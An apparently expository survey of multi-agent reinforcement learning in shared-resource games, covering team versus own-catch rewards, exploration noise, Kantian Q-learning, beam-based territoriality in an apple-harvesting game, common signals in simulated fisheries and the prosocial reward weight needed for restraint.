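| ε | Random requests in training | Chosen requests in training | Total in training | Total after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.6 | 42.3 | 52.9 | 47 |
| 0.3 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 50.1 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 53.1 | 0.5 | 53.6 | 1 |

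In all three cases, the boats learned to bring the fleet's total catch close to 50 tons, the amount the team reward favours. But that total included random fishing, and the more random fishing there was, the less the boats caught once it stopped.

A single boat could explain the odd equality score of 0.84 at ε = 0.5. The averages fit a case where one of the 25 boats in the five runs requests 5 tons a month and the other 24 request nothing. Equality would then be 0.2 in that boat's run and 1 in the four runs where no boat catches anything, which averages to 0.84.

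*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) describes a general version of this difficulty, called the alter-exploration problem. Agents adjust to their teammates' random actions as if their teammates' policies had changed. The chance that at least one of $n$ agents explores in a given step is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At ε = 0.1, that is 41 per cent with five boats and practically 100 per cent with 200.

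Heavy exploration does less harm when random actions don't deplete a resource. Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained team-reward learners with ε = 0.5 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learners learned to cooperate in every round. A random defection lowers the pair's score in that round, but the payoffs in the next round stay the same.

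### Unequal shares and large fleets

At ε = 0.1, the five team-reward boats caught nearly as much as possible but divided it unequally. The team reward depends only on the total catch, so a fleet gets the same reward whether each boat takes 10 tons a month or the boats take 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5. The unequal split has an equality of 0.72 and an over-usage of 20 per cent, close to the trained fleets' 0.70 and 16 per cent. Over a year, the boat with the largest catch would land 240 tons and the two with the smallest would land 60 each.

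Once a few boats have settled on large catches, the others have no reason to ask for more, because a higher total would deplete the lake and lower everyone's reward. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar "lazy agent" problem, in which some agents learn a good policy early and the rest have less incentive to keep exploring because their actions may interfere.

The next table gives the yearly catch per boat under the team reward, in tons, with the months survived in brackets.

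| Boats | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 113 (12.0) | 62 (12.0) | 2 (12.0) |
| 10 | 107 (12.0) | 30 (12.0) | 0 (12.0) |
| 100 | 32 (3.2) | 40 (10.0) | 12 (12.0) |
| 200 | 20 (1.0) | 24 (3.2) | 48 (5.4) |

The exploration rate that works best with five or ten boats fails with 100, and with 200 boats no rate comes near the benchmark. The reward still favours conservation in these fleets, but each boat has trouble finding out what its own request contributed, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem.

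Suppose all boats explore with ε = 0.5 and otherwise ask for 10 tons, and the lake has enough fish to fill every request. If one of five boats asks for 10 tons more, the average catch rises by 2 tons, while the random requests of the other four typically move it by about 5. If one of 200 boats does the same, the average rises by 0.05 tons, while the others' random requests typically move it by about 0.9. The noise is about 18 times the effect in the large fleet, compared with 2.6 times in the small one, so a boat in the large fleet would need roughly 50 times as many months to average out the noise.

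Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is a general limit. In the worst case, agents that learn only from a global reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents. Experiments also provide evidence that the noise itself slows learning. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), teams of nine agents trained either on a shared reward or on a signal that had the same average effect but left out the random variation caused by teammates. The less noisy signal did better in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, where the shared reward is less noisy to begin with, reducing the noise brought no improvement.

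In large fleets, a single boat can also rarely prevent a collapse. With 200 boats, the lake holds 4,000 tons and collapses if fewer than 200 tons remain. Random requests add up to 4,250 tons on average, so the lake usually collapses even if one boat gives up a request for 50 tons, and that boat gains nothing by holding back. In a fleet of five that fishes at random, one boat can often save the lake by asking for nothing. The 200-boat fleets ended up asking for between 18.8 and 28.1 tons per boat, not far from the random average of 21.25.

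### Kantian equilibrium

Kant-Q takes its objective from the economist John Roemer. In *Kantian optimization* (Roemer, 2012), he considers fishers who share a lake. Instead of the best response to what the others do, as in a Nash equilibrium, a Kantian fisher picks what it would like everyone to do. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only in ways they could want everybody to act. If $r(a, a, \dots, a)$ is what one player gets when all players choose $a$, a simple Kantian equilibrium is the action

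$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; r(a, a, \dots, a)$$

A Kantian objective differs from an altruistic one, such as a team reward, which counts neighbours' catches as well as the boat's own. A Kantian boat is still rewarded only for its own catch, but it compares only outcomes in which all boats act alike.

On the lake with five boats, we can work out what each common request at a full lake is worth to a boat, provided that all the boats follow the best common policy afterwards:

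| Every boat asks for | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each boat (γ = 0.9) | 90 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 20 |

The Kantian choice is 10 tons each, and from a full lake no other arrangement could make one boat better off without making another worse off. The five boats together get 500 tons' worth of catches, as much as a sole owner could. Asking for 15 tons comes close because the boats can let the lake recover for a month and then return to 10 tons each.

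Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, proves a general version of this for games in which more fishing by anyone always hurts everyone else:

1. Suppose that some other set of fishing efforts leaves nobody worse off than the Kantian equilibrium and at least one fisher better off.
2. Take the fisher who fishes least in that arrangement. If everyone else cut back to the same effort, this fisher would do better still.
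3. The fisher would then prefer everybody to fish at that lower level instead of at the Kantian level.
4. But the Kantian level is by definition the one that each fisher most wants everybody to adopt, so no such arrangement can exist.

### How Kant-Q learns

A Kant-Q boat keeps the same 88-entry table as an own-catch boat, but each entry has a different meaning. The entry for 10 tons at a full lake estimates the return if every boat asks for 10 tons and all then follow the best common policy. After each month the boat also receives a match bit, which is 1 if all boats made the same request and 0 otherwise. The boat makes the ordinary Q-learning update if the bit is 1 and leaves its table unchanged if it is 0. For example, if all five boats ask for 10 tons, each updates its entry for 10, but if one of them asks for 15 instead, no boat updates its table.

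Under this rule, every update is a sample from a single-agent problem in which the action "10" means that all boats ask for 10. This is because, in a matched month, the next stock and each boat's average catch depend only on the current stock and the common request. The other boats still affect when an entry is updated, but they no longer change the value it moves towards, which they do in independent Q-learning.

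The proof of convergence uses the operator $H$, which replaces every entry by its average update target:

$$(HQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is a boat's average catch when all boats ask for $a$ at stock $s$, and $s'$ is the resulting stock. If the entries of two tables differ by at most $d$, their highest entries at $s'$ also differ by at most $d$. The catches are the same in both, so after one application of $H$ the tables differ by at most $\gamma d$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each application shrinks any difference by at least a tenth, so there is only one table that $H$ does not change. The convergence guarantee for a single Q-learner therefore holds here too, and every boat's table approaches that one as long as every entry keeps receiving updates. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that choosing the highest entries of this table gives a Kantian equilibrium, and that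 every symmetric Markov game has one.

Independent exploration breaks the condition that every entry keeps receiving updates. If no boat currently rates a request highest, all five must happen to explore it in the same month. With ε = 0.5 and eight requests, the probability is $(0.5/8)^5$, or about one in a million per visit to that stock. With 200 boats, it is about one in $10^{241}$. The large fleets therefore learned almost nothing, and their average request of 22.1 tons is close to that of random tables.

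The five-boat average survival of 5.4 months is consistent with two runs that lasted the whole year and three that collapsed in the first month. The boats probably kept repeating requests that matched early on, because their initial entries all lie between 0 and 1 and the first update replaces an entry completely. After one matched month at 20 tons, for example, every boat would rate that request far above all the untried ones.

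Shared exploration removes the problem. Before training, the boats agree on a seed, the starting number for a random-number generator. Each boat runs its own copy of the generator, so they all make the same random request every month without communicating. Each possible request has a one-in-eight chance of being made per visit, whatever the size of the fleet. After training, each boat chooses its highest entry. Fleets of 5, 10, 100 and 200 boats all reached the benchmark exactly.

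But shared exploration also makes it hard to credit the Kantian objective with this success. If the match bit is always 1, Kant-Q never skips an update, so an own-catch boat trained with the same seed would make exactly the same updates. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the own-catch boats only with independent exploration. The jump from 20 to 120 tons therefore comes from training boats only on common requests, a version of the exploring in unison that Matignon and colleagues mention as a remedy. The match bit matters only when boats explore independently, and Kant-Q failed in those runs.

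### When boats differ or do not cooperate

Kant-Q requires all boats to have the same possible requests, observe the same stock and value each common request equally. If one boat has higher costs or a larger crew to feed, the boats may disagree about which common request is best. Roemer's version for unequal fishers is an outcome in which nobody would want everyone to scale their fishing up or down by the same factor. He proves that this outcome is efficient if the catch goes to fishers in proportion to their effort. Bharadwaj and colleagues leave extending their algorithm to such cases for future work.

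Acting alike can also be wasteful among identical agents. *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation* (Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 2017) gives the example of a meal that is better if one person hunts and the other gathers than if both do the same. Something similar happens on the lake at a stock of 60 tons. If all five boats request the same amount, the best request is zero, which is worth 90 to each boat because the lake is full again the next month. If two boats took 5 tons each, the remaining 50 would still double to 100. Those two boats would get 95 and the other three would lose nothing, but a Kantian boat never considers that option.

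Shared exploration is also harder to use in practice. Four of the eight possible requests would empty a full lake if every boat made the same one, so training this way needs a simulator or a lake that somebody can restock. The boats' owners must also agree on a random seed beforehand and trust one another to use it.

A trained fleet has no defence against a boat that does not follow the common policy. Suppose four Kantian boats each take 10 tons from a full lake and the fifth takes 30. The remaining 30 tons double to 60, and at that stock the Kantian boats don't fish, so that the lake can recover. The fifth takes another 30, the lake returns to 60, and the cycle repeats. By the end of the year the fifth boat has caught 360 tons and the others have caught 10 each.

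If the uncooperative boat is present during training and always asks for 50 tons, matches happen only when every boat asks for 50. The entry for 50 at a full lake then rises to about 20 while the others stay below 1, so the Kantian boats also learn to ask for 50. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q neither detects nor punishes defectors. They suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and adding a fallback for when they are not. An existing method, Foolproof Cooperative Learning, does retaliate, but it needs values for joint actions, which become unmanageable in large fleets.

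Roemer says that Kantian behaviour depends on trust. He does not claim that it is rational in a one-off game between strangers, and he notes that cooperation can break down if some people cooperate only as long as enough others do.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre tested people in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earned a player 5 euros more than cooperating. Thirteen of 46 participants (28 per cent) cooperated. When the same payoffs depended on the temperature in Istanbul instead of another person's choice, none of 20 participants chose the lower-paying option. Among participants who knew that the other player was cooperating, 49 per cent cooperated.

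## Do agents rewarded only for their own catch always destroy the stock?

Agents rewarded only for their own catch do not always destroy the stock. The boats that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained with this reward emptied their lake in the first month, but agents with the same kind of reward have sustained a resource in two other games. In one, agents collected apples and learned to shut each other out. In the other, a simulated fishery, small fleets limited their catch without any help, and larger fleets did so once the boats could observe a shared signal unrelated to fish. The outcome was affected by what the agents could do to one another, what they could observe and how they learned.

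### Apples that grow only near other apples

In Perolat and colleagues' apple game, twelve agents walk around a map and receive a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A new apple can grow in an empty spot only if other apples remain within two squares.

| Apples nearby | Chance of a new apple per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
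| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Whoever eats the last apple in a patch destroys that patch until the episode ends, after 1,000 steps.

An agent alone on the map has good reason to leave that apple. Suppose ten empty spots surround it. Eating it brings a reward of 1 and nothing more. If the agent waits, a new apple appears after about ten steps on average, and others follow. At the game's discount factor of 0.99, the first new apple is worth about 0.9 now. Perolat and colleagues trained a lone agent on a map so small that a player moving at random sometimes ate every apple. The agent learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy.

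When a group of agents trained on a larger, open map, their behavior went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes and which the researchers call naïvety, the agents wandered about and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total catch was close to its peak. The agents could fire a beam that takes a rival out of play, but they found no use for it and soon stopped firing it.

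From about episode 900, the agents were good enough at finding apples to strip the map of them, a phase Perolat and colleagues call "tragedy". Halfway through a typical episode, no apples were left and none could grow. Although each agent had become better at finding apples, all of them were worse off, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when they moved at random.

The catch began to recover around episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity. Firing the beam doesn't directly change the reward of the shooter or the target, and aiming takes time. But when apples are scarce, an agent that removes a rival can eat the apples the rival would have taken. The agents learned this when apples were scarce, then began to fire when apples were plentiful too. The peace metric, the average number of agents in play, fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly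 above their levels at the start of training.

The recovery came from having fewer agents in play at any moment, not from agents learning to take less. Those that remained could harvest quickly without exhausting the patches. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, and those agents frequently stripped the map before the episode ended. Their final sustainability was considerably lower, which is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery.

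The beam was a wasteful way to conserve apples. Perolat and colleagues mixed policies that used the beam with policies that did not, in different proportions, in groups of twelve. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent always did better with the beam, whatever the others did, so in equilibrium every agent uses it. But the group's average return was highest when about seven of the twelve did not use it. One conference reviewer thought the plot peaked at six. The same reviewer asked how many training runs the main curves average, and the published caption does not give a number.

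### Territory

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether that agent would use it to claim an area for itself. The agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and generally kept its apples in good supply. The other eleven roamed the rest of the map and depleted it. The agent with the beam collected more apples per episode than the others.

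This matches the arithmetic for a sole owner. On a shared lake, other boats catch most of the fish that one boat leaves, but an agent that can keep rivals out gets the full benefit of whatever it spares. All twelve agents had the same reward and learning program, but only the one that could exclude others had a strong reason to conserve.

Exclusion also determines who gets the harvest. In another experiment, every agent had the beam, and walls divided the apples into separate regions. Inequality was greater when each region had a single entrance than when it had several or when there were no walls, because one entrance is easier to defend. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region had denser apples, which regrow faster.

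Real fishers also divide up the water, and Perolat and colleagues cite studies of lobster fishing in Maine and Northumberland. In the game, though, a territory belongs to whoever can hold it by force. No rule stops the owner from taking all the fish there or requires compensation for the agents kept out.

The beam is just as useful to an agent that wants to strip the map. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives average rewards per step for a version with two agents:

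| Behaviour | Reward of each agent per step |
|---|---|
| Both wait for apples to regrow and neither fires | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Both fire and strip the map | 0.06 and 0.06 |
| One fires and strips the map, the other does neither | 0.9 and −0.01 |

An agent that attacks a peaceful neighbour triples its reward, but if both attack, each gets a fifth of what it would have received if neither had attacked.

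### A fishery where boats cannot see the stock

Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, used a model based on the economics of commercial fishing. Their boats have no beam and no territory. At each step, a boat chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the catch depends on the total effort $E$ and on the stock $s$:

$$H = \min\big(s,\; q(s)\,E\big), \qquad q(s) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{s}{2S_{eq}}\right)$$

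Here $S_{eq}$ is the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. The factor $q$, called catchability, makes fish harder to catch as they become scarce. The boats divide the catch in proportion to their efforts, and each boat's reward is its own catch. The fish left in the water, $x = s - H$, then grow to

$$s' = x\,e^{\,r\,(1 - x/S_{eq})}$$

In the main experiments the growth rate $r$ is 1, so a very small stock multiplies by almost $e \approx 2.7$ per step.

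To measure how hard a fishery is to conserve, Danassis and colleagues consider a fleet whose $N$ boats always use full effort. The fleet catches a share $a = N/(2S_{eq})$ of the stock as long as the stock is no more than twice $S_{eq}$.

1. If $a$ is at least 1, the fleet catches everything in one step. This happens when $S_{eq} \le N/2$, the limit of immediate depletion.
2. If $a$ is smaller, a share $1-a$ of the fish remains. When the stock is very small, it changes by a factor of about $(1-a)e^r$ per step, so it survives only if this factor exceeds 1.
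3. Rearranging gives the limit of sustainable harvesting,

$$S_{eq} > \frac{e^r N}{2(e^r - 1)} \approx 0.79N \quad \text{for } r = 1$$

Danassis and colleagues describe each fishery by a multiplier $M$, its unfished stock divided by $0.79N$. No fleet can destroy the stock when $M$ is above 1, but a fleet at full effort empties the fishery at once when $M$ is below about 0.63. Between these values, the same algebra shows that boats that hold their average effort constant wipe out the stock if that effort is higher than $M$.

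With eight boats and $M = 0.4$, the unfished stock is $0.4 \times 0.79 \times 8 \approx 2.53$. Its catchability is 1/2, so eight boats at full effort could land 4 units, more than the stock contains. The stock can survive constant fishing only if the boats' average effort is below 0.4. The best steady plan is an average effort of about 0.27, which yields 0.84 units per step, or roughly 418 over an episode of 500 steps. When Danassis and colleagues trained boats with PPO and rewarded them only for their own catches, the stock lasted 11 steps and the boats landed 4.7 units in total.

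With slightly more fish ($M = 0.5$), eight boats with the same reward and program kept the stock from running out for an average of 482 of the 500 steps without any help. Fishing at full effort would have emptied the fishery in the first step.

### Why a small fleet can hold back

Part of the explanation is that a boat in this fishery cannot take the whole stock by itself. At $M = 0.5$, one of eight boats at full effort catches about 16 per cent of the stock per step, so it always has later catches to lose, unlike a boat that can empty the lake in one month.

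We can work out how far this goes if we ignore discounting and assume that each boat chooses one effort level, keeps it forever and wants the largest steady catch for itself. Let $a$ again be the share of the stock that the fleet catches per step, and let $\ell = \ln\frac{1}{1-a}$.

1. In a steady state, the fish left in the water must grow by a factor of $1/(1-a)$ to replace the catch. With $r = 1$, the growth rule then gives $x = S_{eq}(1-\ell)$.
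2. The stock before fishing is $x/(1-a)$, so a boat with effort $\varepsilon$ catches $\varepsilon(1-\ell)/\big(2(1-a)\big)$ per step.
3. More effort raises $\varepsilon$ but also raises $a$, which lowers the stock. If no boat can gain by changing its own effort, and all choose the same one, then

$$N = \frac{a\,\ell}{(1-a)(1-\ell)}$$

| Boats | Share of the stock caught per step | Fleet's catch compared with the best steady catch |
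|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 100% |
| 4 | 54% | 80% |
| 8 | 57% | 59% |
| 64 | 62% | 13% |

The stock dies out if the fleet takes more than 63 per cent per step. Selfish boats that reach this equilibrium overfish without destroying the stock, as the two countries do in Levhari and Mirman's model. But the margin for error shrinks as the fleet grows, and 64 boats that explore at random could easily exceed it.

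Danassis and colleagues report an average effort for only one fleet, and it fits this picture fairly well. At $M = 0.5$, four boats without a signal settled at about 40 per cent of full effort, which is between the best steady plan for the whole fleet (34 per cent) and the equilibrium for selfish boats (43 per cent).

Depletion can also be stable. If seven of eight boats fish at full effort at $M = 0.5$, they empty an untouched fishery even if the eighth doesn't fish at all. As on the lake, the own-catch reward allows both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the fleet's experience in training.

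### What a meaningless signal changes

Danassis and colleagues let each boat observe only its own effort in the previous step and the catch it got. From these a boat could in principle work out the previous stock, since catch divided by effort equals $q(s)$, but it could not tell what the other boats were about to do.

In a second set of runs, all the boats also observed the same signal, which cycled through a fixed series of values, usually as many as there were boats. The signal started at a random value in each episode and carried no information about the fish. The reward, the growth of the fish and the learning program stayed the same.

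The table shows how many of the 500 steps the stock survived, first without the signal and then with it, averaged over eight training runs.

| $M$ | 8 boats | 16 boats | 32 boats | 64 boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11 → 491 | 6 → 474 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| 0.5 | 482 → 500 | 240 → 496 | 2 → 120 | 3 → 2 |
| 0.6 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 496 | 2 → 438 | 3 → 7 |
| 0.8 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 201 → 500 | 22 → 67 |
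| 0.9 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 275 → 500 | 53 → 500 |
| 1.0 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 |

For eight boats at $M = 0.4$, the signal raised the total catch from 4.7 to 160 units, still only about 38 per cent of the best steady catch. Survival alone is also a poor guide to the catch. At $M = 1$, all fleets of 64 boats lasted the full episode, but they landed 297 units without the signal and 5,351 with it.

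Danassis and colleagues report that the signal increased the total catch by an average of 258 per cent across 44 combinations of fleet size and scarcity. Four combinations, with gains of between 1,400 and 3,306 per cent, account for three-quarters of that average, and the median gain is about 19 per cent. The signal mattered most where the boats would otherwise have destroyed the stock and coordination could still save it. It made almost no difference where fish were too scarce for any trained fleet to conserve them, and only a modest difference in most fisheries that were already safe.

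Some fleets used the signal to take turns. In one run with four boats and four signal values, boats 1 and 3 fished at two of the values and boats 2 and 4 at the other two. A pair of boats with three signal values alternated on two of them and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover. In the scarcest fishery that eight boats could sustain with the signal, about 30 per cent of the boats made a high effort at any moment and 61 per cent made almost none. Without the signal, 84 per cent of the boats in the corresponding fishery made a moderate effort.

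Turn-taking does not guarantee a larger catch. In the setting where the four boats fished in pairs, the average total catch was 179 units without the signal and 187 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. With two boats at $M = 0.5$, the signal lowered the catch from 122 to 112. The signal may help mainly by making the other boats more predictable. If half of a large fleet reliably stays in port at a given signal value, a boat that fishes then gets a steadier return for its effort, which is easier to learn from.

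The signal can work with fewer or more values than there are boats. With 32 boats in moderately scarce fisheries, the catch rose by an average of 263 per cent with a cycle of 16 values, 341 per cent with 32 and 474 per cent with 48. Danassis and colleagues suggest that longer cycles leave more room for fallow periods.

Unlike the territories in the apple game, these arrangements left the boats with similar catches. Turn-taking also excludes boats, but only temporarily. Danassis and colleagues measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all boats catch the same amount. The index averaged above 0.97 in every combination of fleet size and scarcity, with and without the signal.

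The learning method also mattered. Danassis and colleagues tried deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another method for actions that vary continuously, and never found a sustainable policy with it, whether or not the boats had the signal. They suspect, but did not test, that PPO did better because it limits how far a policy can change in one update. A sudden jump in effort can wipe out a scarce stock, leaving the boats with nothing to learn from.

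Information also changed the outcome in a simulated water supply. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) trained four controllers to open or close valves on a shared tank. They compared seven learning systems, which differed in what the controllers could observe about their neighbours and whether they could send messages. The systems led to different equilibria. Learned messages tended to improve cooperation, but most equilibria still wasted water. In the one system where cooperation was both stable and best for everyone, each controller's reward also included part of its neighbours' rewards, so information alone does not explain that result. The tank also refills at a constant rate, whereas a fish stock grows more slowly once it is small.

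### Later attempts to reproduce the recovery

The collapse in the apple game has been much easier to reproduce than the recovery. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the recovery with deep Q-learning, though in a single run. Their PPO agents never recovered from the collapse.

Deep Q-learning does not reliably produce the recovery either. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten such agents equipped with a beam and averaged the results over ten runs. Each agent's return rose to about 67 apples early in training, then fell to about 50. The average time at which the agents collected apples dropped from around step 480 to step 260, a sign that they were exhausting the patches earlier. Training lasted more than 5,000 episodes, over three times as long as Perolat and colleagues' agents needed before their catch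 began to recover.

The two games differ in ways that might matter. Wu and Silva's agents see five squares in each direction, while those of Perolat and colleagues see twenty squares ahead. An agent that sees rivals only when they are close may find it harder to defend an area. The maps and the number of agents also differ, and no experiment has changed these features one at a time.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in its baseline agents, which ended their episodes with hardly any apples on the map. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) used a version of the game in which an agent loses 1 point for firing the beam and 50 for being hit. Its seven PPO agents, each trained on its own reward, also overharvested. Agents that also gave weight to the others' gains collected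 twice as much in total and ate their apples four times later on average. Because an agent in this version loses points whenever it drives a rival away, the route to recovery that worked in 2017 is less rewarding.

Dividing the map with walls has not reliably helped either. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on three apple maps, one open and two divided into rooms that agents could defend with a beam.

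| Map | Return with own reward | Return with shared reward | Apples left with own reward | Apples left with shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves stripped all three maps, including the one where a single agent could have guarded a room. But the walls made the group less vulnerable to a lone overharvester. When Guo and colleagues mixed agents from the two kinds of training, one selfish agent could do severe damage on the open map. In the rooms with one entrance, it took more than one selfish agent, because an agent that has emptied its own room must first find its way into the other room.

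Sharing a neural network may have kept these agents from forming territories. In Guo and colleagues' main training runs, all agents use the same network, so whatever one learns changes the policy of all the others. In Perolat and colleagues' walled maps, inequality arose because one agent learned to guard a region before the rest did, which can't happen when all agents share a network.

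## How much must an agent value the others' catch?

The own-catch reward and the team reward are the two ends of a scale. A prosocial reward can lie anywhere between them. Each boat receives its own catch plus a weight $w$ times the catch of all the other boats:

$$\tilde r_i = r_i + w \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

At $w = 0$ this is the own-catch reward, and at $w = 1$ every boat is rewarded for the fleet's total. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their boats only at these two values. In the simplified lake, we can calculate the value of $w$ between 0 and 1 above which restraint gives a boat more reward than overfishing.

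### The weight that makes restraint pay

As before, all $N$ boats but one take their equal share of half the stock. For each ton that the remaining boat leaves, it can catch $(N+1)/N$ tons next month, and the others catch $(N-1)/N$. A prosocial boat also values the others' part, at $w$ per ton. After discounting, leaving the ton pays if

$$\frac{\gamma\big[(N+1) + w(N-1)\big]}{N} \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w \ge \frac{N(1-\gamma)/\gamma - 1}{N-1}$$

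At $w = 1$ the condition becomes $2\gamma \ge 1$, the same as for a boat fishing alone. At $\gamma = 0.9$, boats in fleets of up to nine need not value the others' catch, because a selfish boat already benefits from restraint.

| Boats | Smallest weight on each other boat (γ = 0.9) | Combined weight on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.064 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.093 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 21 |
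| 1,000 | 0.110 | 110 |

With 200 boats, a weight of about 0.11 is enough. At that weight, restraint is worth 100 tons of the boat's own catch plus $0.11 \times 19{,}900$ for the others', or 2,289, while stripping the lake is worth $2{,}010 + 0.11 \times 1{,}990$, or 2,229. The required weight never rises above 1/9, however large the fleet. In a very large fleet, a ton left in the water returns about one ton to the boat that left it and about one ton to everyone else. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the boat's own ton is worth 0.9, so the others' ton has to make up only the remaining 0.1.

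The weight of 0.11 applies to each of 199 neighbours, so together their catches count 21 times as much as the boat's own. The exact figure applies only to the simplified lake. When requests are capped at 50 tons, the damage one boat can do, and therefore the weight needed to deter it, depends on how soon the others cut back.

### Why everyone may still grab

The calculation assumes that the other boats leave half the fish. If they each ask for 50 tons, they empty the lake whatever the remaining boat does, as a selfish fleet would. If the remaining boat also asks for 50, it gets 20 tons on average. If it asks for nothing, the others catch those 20 tons, which are worth $20w$ to it. Asking for 50 is therefore better for any weight below 1, and at $w = 1$ the boat is indifferent. So grabbing can remain stable even when a prosocial reward makes restraint stable.

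Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt. Each of two players chooses between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both hunt, and gathering mushrooms, which is safe. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to gather. When the penalty for hunting alone is large enough, pairs of learners usually end up gathering, because a small doubt about the partner makes each play safe, which gives the partner more reason to doubt.

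Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018) found in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* that a prosocial reward makes the better equilibrium easier to reach. For example, suppose a shared stag is worth 5 to each player, mushrooms are worth 1, and a lone hunter loses 5. A selfish player should hunt only if it believes the probability that its partner will hunt is above 0.6. A player that values its partner's reward as much as its own should hunt if that probability is above 0.3, because staying home might leave its partner to hunt alone.

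They trained pairs of agents from random starting policies in several games with this structure. In one, plants appeared on a small grid. A young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature one gave 2 points to both agents. Making just one agent in a pair prosocial could help both reach the better equilibrium. But one prosocial boat among 200 could not stop the others from emptying the lake.

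### How much sharing agents have needed in practice

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the smallest amount of sharing that turns overharvesting agents into conserving ones. Their agents agree in advance to exchange a fixed part of their rewards. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ and divides the rest equally among the others:

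$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Dividing by $s$ does not change an agent's best policy and recovers the prosocial reward, with $w = (1-s)/\big((n-1)s\big)$. Equal division, $s = 1/n$, gives $w = 1$.

Willis and colleagues used a version of the apple game with seven agents and six patches. They first trained a single agent with PPO, then added others one at a time, each rewarded for its own apples. Groups of two, three and four kept the patches alive in all five training runs. With five or more agents the harvest collapsed, which fits the idea that each agent bears a smaller part of the damage in a larger group.

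Willis and colleagues then continued training the seven agents that had learned to strip the map, raising the amount of sharing in steps. They deliberately made the task hard by starting the agents in the bad equilibrium.

| Weight on each other agent ($w$) | Share kept ($s$) | Group's total reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
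| 0.40 | 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

All five groups stopped depleting the stock once the weight reached a threshold somewhere between 0.33 and 0.40. The large spread at lower weights suggests that some groups recovered there and others did not. Five runs is a small sample, and Willis and colleagues note that longer training might shift the threshold slightly.

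The weight needed depended on the agents' prior experience, as expected from the argument about two equilibria. Agents that had only harvested alone before being put together learned to conserve at a weight slightly below this range, though more slowly. Agents that already overharvest may need a higher weight than agents that have never met.

In this second test, agents did best when they shared rewards at the threshold rather than receiving a full team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that giving each agent a larger stake in its own harvest may ease the credit assignment and "lazy agent" problems. The agents still coordinated poorly. The seven together collected fewer apples than one agent alone on the map, so all of them would have done better if six had stayed out of the way and shared the seventh's harvest.

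The amount of sharing needed also depends on the map. Guo and colleagues tested different amounts on their three apple maps and found that some sharing was necessary on each. An exchange ratio of 0.75 was enough on the two maps divided into rooms, but the open map, where restraint is harder to learn, required a fully common reward. A weight that works in one fishery may therefore not work in another, even when the stocks regrow in similar ways.

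Willis and colleagues propose that countries could exchange part of their fishing profits in the same way. Each country would then lose money when another country's catch fell. A contract would set the weight each country gives to the others' profits, so the countries would not need to care about each other, but they would have to report their profits honestly.

### Young fish and mature fish

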